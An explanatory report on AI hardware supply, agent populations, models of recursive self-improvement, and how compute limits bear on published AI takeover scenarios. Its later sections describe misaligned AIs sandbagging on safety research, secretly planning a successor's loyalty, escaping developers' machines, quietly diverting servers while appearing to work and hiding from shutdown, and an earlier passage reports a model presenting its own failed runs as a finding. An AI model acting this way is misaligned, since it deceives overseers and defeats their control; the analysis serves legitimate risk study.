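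The software company MindStudio quotes Anthropic's head of growth as saying that many more customers reached their five-hour limit than their weekly one. This suggests that the limits mostly interrupted short periods of heavy use, which fits a shortage at busy times better than one that lasts all week. (A vendor's blog is a weak source for this, and Anthropic also chose where to set each limit.)

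Anthropic responded by getting more chips. According to Epoch AI, the company spent nearly 23 times as much on computing in the third quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2023, when it spent $433 million. It also took over Colossus 1, an older data centre in Memphis that xAI, now SpaceXAI, had no use for. According to MindStudio, the site has 220,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s. If each chip served an eighth as many agents as a GB300, the site could run between 27,000 and 140,000 frontier agents. This range is probably a little high, because the one-eighth figure is an estimate for the H200, which has more memory than the H100.

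Some newer models have lower token prices than their predecessors, although Epoch AI expected in May 2026 that a shortage would push up the price of tokens from large models. In November 2026, OpenAI set the token prices of GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, less than it charged for Fable 5.1.

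Prices can fall even during a shortage, because newer chips and better software reduce the cost of a token, and the lower price can still be too low to balance supply and demand. Competition may also keep companies from charging more. Subscription prices have mostly stayed the same, so companies ration subscriptions mainly through quotas. Still, if capacity had been severely short in November, two competitors would have had little reason to cut prices within weeks of each other.

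Anthropic also lets customers run the model 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token, according to the blogger Zvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. On the GB300s that SemiAnalysis tested, making each user's output 2.3 times as fast cut total output by a factor of 14. Anthropic could hardly offer the faster service at double the price if its total output fell that much, so its normal service probably runs well below the top speed of its hardware.

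### A shortage at current prices

A company that can run 50,000 agents at once has a shortage if customers want 100,000 at its price of $10 an hour each. If it raises the price to $20 and demand halves, the shortage ends without any new chips. A physical ceiling is different, because once every suitable chip is running agents at the minimum acceptable speed, no more agents can run at any price until new hardware arrives.

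The usage limits of 2026 are evidence of a shortage in the first sense. While Anthropic was restricting its customers, xAI had a data centre full of chips that it couldn't use. Anthropic also kept many of its own chips on research and training when it could have used them to serve more customers. At a physical ceiling, there would have been no unused chips and none to move from other work.

A shortage can still be evidence about the hardware limit, because when many companies are short of capacity at once, they bid against each other for the same chips and the spare ones get used up. The high profits of memory makers show that this has already happened with new hardware. The evidence is weaker for chips already installed, and the token counts suggest that much of the world's stock is used for something other than serving language models.

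### Why a running agent is not yet a full worker

Anthropic's 30,000 agents would match about 126,000 full-time employees in hours worked, but they needed people to direct and check them. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, this means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

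Epoch AI tested how far models are from doing an employee's job by giving them its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart describe 11 tasks from the October 2026 round, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders marked the results against the standards Epoch AI applies to people, and a model had to meet all of them before it could take over a task. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The newer models in the November round also fell short (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

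A score of 65% doesn't mean an agent does 65% of a person's work. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected each of these results or sent it back for changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who knew the subject would have had to notice the mistake and repeat the experiment.

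Data from inside AI companies also point to frequent checking. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that models at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes, and models at OpenAI on tasks that take about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. On METR's benchmark, the 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview was four hours.

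Models do better on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid jobs from the website Upwork, which took people an average of 29 hours each. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of them as well as the freelancer had, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. A year earlier, the best model completed 2.5%.

The models had up to 24 hours per job. If Fable 5.2 always used all of that time, and the jobs it completed were of average length, each hour it ran produced acceptable work that would take a person half an hour. An agent running nonstop at that rate would do the work of about two full-time employees, not the four that comparing hours alone would give. It would do more if it finished jobs early, and less if it succeeded mostly on shorter ones. A person would still have to find and redo the 59% of jobs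 that were not acceptable.

The value of an agent can therefore change much faster than the number of agents. Fable 5.1 completed 17.9% of the same freelance jobs. If Fable 5.2 needs about the same hardware per agent, replacing Fable 5.1 with it more than doubled the acceptable work that a fixed stock of chips could do.

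## Economic models of growth on limited hardware

Each chip does more AI work every year because models and serving software improve. At a fixed level of ability, these improvements already raise the AI population faster than new hardware does. Economists disagree about whether AI systems could take over the job of making these improvements and do it fast enough for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. A September 2026 estimate by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggests that the feedback is still too weak for that but is getting stronger.

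### Hardware and copies per unit of hardware

The size of the AI population is a product:

copies = hardware × copies per unit of hardware

The number of copies that can run at once is the number of chips times the number of copies each chip can serve. If the stock of chips triples in a year and each chip can serve twice as many copies, the population grows sixfold. The total work done is the population times the work each copy does.

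The 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity described earlier combines 2.6-fold growth in rated speed with better chip designs. It covers only hardware, so smaller models and better serving software increase capacity further.

A single use of AI can grow much faster for a while if a company moves chips to it. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the cost of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers, measured at API prices, was doubling every month. If those agents had started with 1% of the company's chips and kept growing at that rate, they would need all of them in under seven months, unless each agent came to need less computing power. Such fast growth is mostly due to the small share of the hardware that a new use starts with.

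### The falling price of fixed performance

Improvements in models and software lower the cost of getting the same result. Emberson and Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they included all the tokens a model used, so a model with cheap tokens did not count as cheaper if it needed far more of them.

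*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from a test of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop. This case is extreme, since the average trend would have produced a drop of only about 47-fold in that time.

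Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, by 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra. Among other estimates, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, while an earlier study by Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the score.

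Better chips explain only a small part of the 13-fold fall. Epoch AI estimates that the calculation speed per dollar of chips on sale rises about 49% a year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of 8.7. If prices moved in step with costs, each unit of hardware would do about 8.7 times as much of the same work after a year.

| Annual fall in price | Work per unit of hardware | Total work, with 2.6 times the hardware |
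|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (average) | 8.7 times | 23 times |
| 4.7-fold (two years after a level is first reached) | 3.2 times | 8 times |

The lower row is probably the better guide to the number of copies. When a company drops an initial premium, its price falls but no chips are freed, and competition should have removed most of that premium by the second year. A reader of Roodman and Bye's post raised the related problem that investors cover AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in price.

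Another reader objected that reaching a benchmark score isn't the same as finishing a job. Someone who hires an agent also pays for failed attempts, for checking, and for a person to approve the result, and the reader expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's tasks support this, since people would still have had to find and correct the models' mistakes.

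### Why the frontier population grows more slowly

These rates apply to copies with a fixed level of ability. As computing gets cheaper, developers also build models that need more of it, and Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on benchmarks has depended on more expensive models.

*Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that an average task in Artificial Analysis' main test cost $3.14 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $3.69 with its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic had cut its charge for writing to the cache by 75%, but the newer model reasoned at greater length and its answers cost more.

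If each frontier task needed 18% more hardware every year, the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity would allow 3.9 times as many frontier tasks. If the hardware per task doubled, the same growth would allow 2.3 times as many. If the hardware per task grew 4.6-fold, the number of frontier tasks wouldn't grow, even though the same chips could run far more copies of last year's model.

A forecast for 2028 therefore depends on which copies it counts. The number of copies as capable as the best models of 2026 could grow 8- to 23-fold a year. The number of copies of whatever model is best at the time will probably grow more slowly than agent capacity. Epoch AI expected that during a shortage some customers would pay more for frontier models, while everyday users would move to smaller ones that would soon match today's frontier.

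### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI automates AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much hardware the scenario needs and how many AI researchers that hardware could run.

Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and their production, measured by area, to grow 1.65-fold, so total computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year. He expected packaging and memory to limit production. He assumed that capacity for both would double each year, but that increasingly difficult manufacturing would reduce the growth in production by a factor of 1.2. On these assumptions, the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

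| End of year | Dean's forecast (H100e) | Later estimates (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 15 to 21.5 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 39 to 56 million, if growth stays at 2.6-fold |
| 2027 | 100 million | 101 to 145 million, if growth stays at 2.6-fold |

The forecast has held up well so far. Memory and packaging were the scarce inputs in 2025, as predicted, and the world will probably reach 100 million H100e on time or a few months early.

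Dean also expected the leading company's share of the stock to rise to 15% or 20%, giving it about 15 million H100e in the last quarter of 2027. OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025, so its stock would have to roughly triple each year to reach that level. That seems achievable, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown around fourfold a year. OpenAI's forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 also fits the 10 gigawatts Dean expected for the leading company.

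In the forecast, the company uses 6% of its hardware, equivalent to about a million H100s, to run AI researchers. Dean assumes that they run on about 10,000 custom chips, each with 100 times the calculation speed of an H100 and 200 times its memory bandwidth.

Dean works out two extremes for 1,000 of these chips and a model with 10 trillion parameters. If each chip holds its own set of weights, it has 11 terabytes left for caches, enough for 440 copies with contexts of 20,000 tokens. Together, the chips then run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If every ten chips share one set of weights and serve only ten copies, the chips run 1,000 copies in total at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is 30 times as fast as in the first case, but total output is one-fifteenth as high.

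In his summary, Dean estimates that about a million copies will be running in late 2027, each at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. His detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, which is about 320 words per second, or 32 times human speed. The total output in the table is therefore about two fifths of what the summary implies.

The number of copies is reasonable by today's standards. A million H100e is about 400,000 GB300s, which could run 400,000 to 2 million frontier agents at one to five per chip. The speed is harder to believe. In MLPerf, a GB300 system running Kimi K3 generated 56 tokens per second per user, about an eighth of Dean's figure. His estimate relies on chips that nobody had designed when he wrote, a model that shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, and apparently full use of the chips' rated bandwidth. If the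 chips delivered 30% of that bandwidth, as in Epoch AI's fit to measured systems, the copies would run at about 130 tokens per second, or ten times human speed.

Nearly all of the acceleration in the scenario has to come from better use of each token, rather than from more or faster copies. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the number of copies doubles from 300,000 to 600,000 and each becomes nearly twice as fast, so their total output grows 3.7-fold. The hardware running them accounts for a factor of 2.5. Over the same months, the scenario assumes that AI's effect on the pace of AI research rises from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2,000. Dean takes the improvement in token use from the rest of *AI 2027*, so even an accurate chip forecast can't confirm it.

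Dean keeps the share for AI researchers at 6% because more of them would run short of computing for experiments. He raises the share for experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. The 4% looks too low, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, though the two figures may reflect different definitions of experiments and training. If experiments already use most of a developer's research computing, the company can't expand them nearly ninefold just by reassigning chips.

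### Researchers and experiments

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI researchers find a way to run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and the new researchers find the next improvement sooner. The main objection is that research also requires experiments, which use computing power. A company with ten times as many researchers and the same chips has to divide the same computing power among ten times as many ideas.

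How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Near zero, each input is useless without more of the other. Above one, a company can make up for a shortage of experiments with enough thinking. With equal weights for researchers (R) and experimental computing (E), a standard formula for research output is

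output = (½ R^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. With ten times the researchers and the same computing, output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8 times what it was. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5, and the same increase in researchers makes output 4.3 times what it was.

| Researchers, with fixed computing | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times the output | 2.7 | 4.3 |
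| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit |

Any elasticity σ below one puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be high. It is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. Evidence that experiments are necessary therefore doesn't show that research would speed up only slightly. Determining whether it would requires a fairly precise estimate of σ.

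Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily researchers and computing can replace each other, using data from leading AI companies on changes in their relative cost. In one version of their model, the two replaced each other easily. In another, which accounted for experiments growing along with the largest models, they could hardly replace each other at all. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Better statistics may not settle the matter, because companies have been adding researchers and chips at the same time, and none has tried multiplying its researchers by a hundred while keeping its computing the same.

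Davidson, who had earlier estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run, argued in 2025 that limited computing power need not block the explosion. A fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year, because better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. More capable researchers could also choose their experiments better, learn more from small ones, and work on improvements that need few experiments, such as software that organises a model's work.

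This argument depends on whether small experiments are informative about large models. If researchers have to test each idea at close to full size, and full size keeps growing, more efficient algorithms won't let them run more tests. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ mainly on this point. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and co-authors, who found that training methods improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Some improvements apparently help only at large scale, so researchers running small experiments could miss them. This is a real problem for Davidson's case, though improvements that work at small scale could still add up to a large speed-up.

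### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the question of substitution by measuring the strength of the whole loop. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. The computing needed to match GPT-2, for example, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, with no additional people or chips. In their basic model, the condition is

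effect of past progress + (effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability) > 1

Efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate if the left side equals one, and growth slows if it is lower. In most industries, the first term is well below one because ideas get harder to find, so growth slows unless AI's own contribution makes up the difference.

The paper measures AI ability with Epoch AI's capability index. It calculates that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, it estimates that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. Over those four points, research productivity would rise by about 41% at the estimated rate, but a self-sustaining acceleration would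 need 75%.

By this measure the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. The paper calls the calculation rough, and its inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer. It cites two estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows across the whole development process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The condition depends on the logarithms of these rates, which differ by a factor of 1.8, slightly more than the factor of 1.7 between 9% and 15%. Companies also don't publish how much computing they use to run AI researchers, which is another input. The paper finds that the gain per point has been rising and doesn't rule out that it could cross the threshold soon.

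Even if it did, the acceleration might not last. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's compute and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute to zero would only double the model's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, as in making inference faster.

Faster inference directly raises the number of copies, but the possible speedup is fairly limited. If chips serving a model use 30% of their rated bandwidth, perfect software could make them at most 3.3 times as fast at the same work. Further speedup would require a smaller model, a more compact cache or a method that reads less memory per token.

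Software progress would speed up more if the supply of hardware also kept growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress, but research becomes ten times as productive during the transition. If computing doubles every six months, the transition takes 18 months.

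If computing stays at its initial level in Gan's equation, the transition requires 0.391 of the model's units of progress at 0.01235 units per month, which takes about 32 months. Hardware growth therefore shortens the transition by about 14 months but doesn't cause the acceleration. The model isn't evidence of how likely such an acceleration is, because Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed the tenfold gain in productivity.

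### Limits of parallel work

In all of these models, a company can speed up research by adding enough researchers and computing power. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. A second research team adds little if it makes the same discovery as the first, whereas a second robot factory doubles output even if it is identical to the first. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

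Trammell therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that lets more researchers work on a problem at once, such as Anthropic's software for teams of agents, or a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at the same time. The useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can organise. If a company runs a million AI researchers but can organise the work of only 50,000, the other 950,000 add nothing.

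One reason for the limit is that some steps have to wait for others. A training run is a long series of updates, each of which starts from the result of the last. More chips allow more training runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run. The other reason is that researchers have to coordinate to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next.

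Growth after automation depends on how fast the ability to organise research improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard models still hold. If it lags behind the number of researchers but improves faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

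Trammell gives several reasons why the limit might not matter soon. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs, so AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. He expects this to raise the limit a lot, but only once. Individual copies could also become smarter, without adding more of them. At present, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a large team adds less variety than expected for its size. Developers could train copies to differ more.

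An operator can also run fewer, faster copies. In Dean's example, the same 1,000 chips could run 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones. If only 1,000 researchers could work together usefully, the fast copies would do 30 times as much thinking per hour as the same number of slow ones, though most of the hardware's potential output would be lost. They would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

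There is little evidence on how many agents can work on a problem before adding more stops helping. Fable 5.2 reportedly coordinated 1,000 subagents for eight days on an operating system, which suggests that the limit can be fairly high for some engineering projects. But an operating system has many parts that programmers can write separately, and the number of agents doesn't show how much of their work was redundant. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same research problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and recording when additional agents stop helping.

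### Feedback through hardware production

AI can also increase its own numbers by helping to produce more hardware. In the simplest version of this loop, which already exists, better models bring in revenue that developers spend on chips to train and run the next models. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the software loop. If the software loop has 60% of the strength it needs, the economic loops would have to supply the other 40%. They leave the economic loops out of their calibration because these loops are slower, and list five further quantities that someone would have to estimate before including them.

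The delay matters because an improvement can't speed up the next one until it is in use. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay as one of the factors that determine how quickly feedback takes effect. A better algorithm can go into use as soon as a developer has tested it and updated its models, while a better factory takes years.

AI can probably affect hardware fastest through chip design, since existing factories can make the new designs. Dean expected leading companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, but thought this would raise the speed of the average new chip only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. Each improvement is harder than the last, and he expected companies to use most of their AI researchers for other work. The benefit for agents could be larger, because his custom chip has twice as much memory bandwidth per unit of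 calculation speed as an H100.

Better chip design can't make up for a shortage of wafers for long. Dean expected that after 2027, wafer supply would slow the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips continue to improve 1.35-fold a year, total computing power would grow only 1.7-fold a year, down from 2.25-fold. To restore the earlier pace, AI would have to help companies build chip factories and the machines inside them much faster.

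Speeding up one step mostly makes the next step the bottleneck. If AI halved the construction time of a chip factory started in late 2026, the first additional accelerators could arrive during 2028 instead of 2029 or early 2030. But many of the lithography machines wouldn't arrive until 2028, so the finished factory might have to wait for them unless ASML and its suppliers also worked faster. The chips would then need a data centre with power.

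Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI has modelled a case in which every tenfold increase in a developer's computing stock adds a year to the time needed to build more. Under that assumption, a cluster expected around 2030 on current trends would arrive around 2035. AI would have to offset this slowdown before it could raise the growth rate of hardware.

The hardware loop is therefore too slow to contribute much to a scenario like *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI codes better than any person in early 2027, and superintelligence exists by the end of that year. If that AI started building a chip factory on its first day and halved the construction time, the factory's first chips would ship in mid-2028 at the earliest.

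## Takeover scenarios and the hardware they assume

In a takeover scenario, AI systems gain so much power that people can no longer control or stop them. The best-known scenarios assume very different numbers of copies. Holden Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of copies, *AI 2027* describes a few hundred thousand very fast ones, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a single model that thinks for 16 hours on 200,000 chips. A shortage of hardware would weaken Karnofsky's scenario far more than the other two.

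### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky asks whether AI systems could overthrow humanity if they all wanted to and worked together. He leaves aside why they might want to. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had mostly imagined a superintelligent AI with overwhelming technology. Karnofsky argues that AIs with ordinary human abilities could also win if there were enough of them.

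Karnofsky starts with several hundred million copies running on the hardware that trained the model. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces but only 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, so his argument depends on further growth. He expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until there are perhaps billions.

He accepts that people could attack or shut down the few sites that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers without interference. Human allies might rent it for them, or they might secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to do their assigned work.

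Karnofsky also considers a world where human-level AI runs on only a small part of the available hardware. He thinks this could be even more dangerous, because an escaped AI would face little competition for the remaining chips. On this view, limiting the number of copies offers little protection if there are plenty of unguarded chips to run more.

Current hardware could not run Karnofsky's starting population of 320 million copies. At one to five frontier agents per GB300, that many copies would need 64 million to 320 million chips, two to ten times the 33 million implied by memory shipments from 2025 through 2027. A developer that kept OpenAI's 8% share of the world's chips could run 320 million copies at some point between 2030 and 2033 if agent capacity grew 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year after 2027. Karnofsky set his scenario around 2036, so his number is plausible for that date if growth continues.

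With a tenth as many copies, the AIs would still outnumber the US armed forces by more than ten to one, but they would equal less than 1% of the world's workers. With a hundredth as many, they would only slightly outnumber those forces, so they could not win by numbers alone and would have to grow first. At 2.6-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years, during which people could discover what was happening.

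The argument also depends on the AIs working together. A reader of the Cold Takes post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even small differences between the goals of powerful AIs might prevent this. Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but that AIs developed in very similar ways had a reasonable chance of sharing many goals, or of finding each other easier to work with than humans. If many AIs sided with humans, a large total number of AIs would not give the attackers an advantage.

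### AI 2027 and the trusted insider

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) needs far fewer copies because its AIs already work inside the leading developer, a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. By September, it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed.

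All these copies run on OpenBrain's own hardware. In June, 250,000 copies of Agent-3 use 6% of the company's computing power, while research experiments use 25%. Early in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has data centres with 2.5 million H100e and 2 gigawatts of power, before it doubles them during 2026. OpenAI actually had fairly similar capacity at the end of 2025, with 1.74 million H100e and 1.9 gigawatts.

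Agent-4 does not share OpenBrain's goals, but it has no reason to escape, because the company trusts it with cybersecurity and with designing the next model, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. The company finds evidence of this when copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research after researchers add random noise to them, as if they had been holding back. In one of the story's two endings, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AIs then gain control of much of the economy, including robot factories, before they kill people in 2030.

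In the story, a stolen model is also of little use without hardware. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, but its national project progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the computing power.

OpenBrain would probably lose much less than nine tenths of its research speed if it ran a tenth as many copies on the same hardware. The March workforce equals 1.5 million top coders working at normal speed, yet it makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because experiments and other work limit its pace.

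Having a tenth as much hardware would matter more, because experiments would shrink too. If progress slowed in proportion, as it does for the Chinese project, the six months between March and September would become five years. With a hundredth as much hardware, they would become 50 years. The AIs could still deceive their developer, but people would have much longer to examine them. The company would also have much less AI work to sell to an economy that is supposed to become dependent on it.

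Current chips are close to the case in which output is ten times lower. At the 56 tokens per second measured for Kimi K3, a copy thinks at about four times the human speed assumed in the scenario. At that rate, 300,000 copies would produce about a twelfth as much as the scenario's copies do in September.

So far, however, hardware has not held the scenario back, and Dean's hardware forecast was roughly on schedule. But a reader commenting on Second Thoughts noted that the scenario's authors had measured overall progress at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and AI's contribution to its own development at only 17% of the predicted value. One of them replied that nobody can observe that contribution directly, and that the figure is low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of its starting value. Eli Lifland, another author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that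 nearly everyone on the team had considered 2027 one of the most likely years for the takeoff, though the lead author's median date had moved later by publication.

### Yudkowsky and Soares and the 16-hour run

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) describes a fictional company, Galvanic, that runs its newly trained model, Sable, for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs. Sable later spreads beyond the company's machines and gathers resources before it becomes superintelligent.

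AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a retelling, quotes the book's estimate of how much its AI, Sable, thinks in one run. Sable thinks in vectors, lists of 16,384 numbers, instead of words. Each GPU produces 100 vectors per second, and together the GPUs produce more than a trillion over the run. If each vector is worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think as much.

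Developers already have this much hardware. Colossus 1 alone has about 220,000 Nvidia chips. The speed is also reasonable if producing a vector takes about as much compute as producing a token. A GB300 produced about 46 tokens per second with Kimi K3 in MLPerf, while the earlier example of a rack running 800 agents with Kimi K2.6 works out to about 390 tokens per second per chip.

With 20,000 GPUs, Sable would need almost a week to do the same amount of thinking, and with 2,000 it would need 67 days. If Galvanic still stopped the run after 16 hours, Sable would have done the equivalent of 1,400 years of human thought with 20,000 GPUs, or 140 years with 2,000. Whether the plan then fails depends on how much thinking it takes to find a way out, which nobody knows.

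*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, says that the details of Sable's later growth are not essential and that the story deliberately uses an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have moved directly to superintelligence. That alternative would require software progress fast enough to cause a software-only intelligence explosion.

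*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* notes that the company could have avoided the danger by not connecting so many GPUs. It also suggests international monitoring of anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Eight H100s could run only about one to five frontier agents, so the paper's concern doesn't depend on a large population of agents.

The scenarios can be compared by converting their output to people thinking at ten words per second:

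| Scenario | People thinking at normal speed | With 10 times less | With 100 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, starting population | 300 million | 30 million | 3 million |
| *AI 2027*, September 2027 | 15 million | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Sable, for 16 hours | 2 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |

The conversion assumes that a word or vector from the AI is worth as much as a word of human thought. Current agents use many tokens, which suggests that their words are worth less, while Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that Sable's vectors could be worth more.

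### How hardware could slow a takeover

The first capable AIs are likely to be few compared with people. All of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run at most a few million frontier agents, which is a strong objection to scenarios in which AIs take over early by outnumbering people.

The objection is much weaker against *AI 2027*, where 300,000 copies are enough because they work inside the company that controls the most advanced AI. Even far smaller groups can take on large projects. In September 2026, OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the mathematics of fluids. That many agents would need between 0.4% and 2% of the AI chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

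Speed could also make up for having few copies. At 50 times human speed, a copy does nearly a year's thinking in a week, so people would have little time to respond to its plans. But current chips lose most of their total output when each copy runs much faster. Fast thinking also doesn't speed up factory construction or biological experiments, except by improving how people plan them.

Large numbers of copies are hard to hide. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of them could fit in a relatively small space, possibly underground. But on current hardware, a million frontier agents would need 0.6 to 2.9 gigawatts of facility power, comparable to the largest data centres in the world. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment of such a site, and its owner or the utility could cut the power.

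A smaller group could hide much more easily. Ten thousand frontier agents would need 6 to 29 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary data centres use. Finding the building only helps if someone is willing to shut it down. In *AI 2027*, the government and OpenBrain agree to build an emergency shutdown system for data centres. The committee knows where Agent-4 is running and has evidence against it, but votes to continue because it fears losing the race.

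AIs trying to rent their own hardware would also have to outbid paying customers. At about $5 per hour for a GB300, running a million frontier agents would cost $9 billion to $44 billion a year. But each agent would need to earn only $1 to $5 an hour to cover its rent, while developers' list prices work out to $9 to $92 for an hour of frontier agent work. If the AIs could sell their work at anything near those prices, they could afford the chips. They might still struggle to find chips to rent, because long contracts tie up much of the supply and a large new customer would push up rents.

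AIs that already controlled a developer's chips would not have to rent any. But the developer would lose revenue if they stopped serving its customers, so their safest course would be to keep doing most of their assigned work, leaving only some of the chips for their own plans.

### Dependence on people

AIs also need people to generate power, repair equipment and make new chips. In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines could not exist without them.

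In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a model of natural selection in which AI systems belong to lineages. Members of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can stop many copies at once. Some copies spend part of their resources helping people, while others use everything to make more copies. After a failure, people decide which systems to restore.

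A lineage of AIs that helps people grows more slowly in normal times, but it is more likely to recover from a failure if people mostly restore the helpful systems. Selection can favour helpful behaviour only if people identify helpful systems accurately enough and AIs cannot do too much of the repair work themselves.

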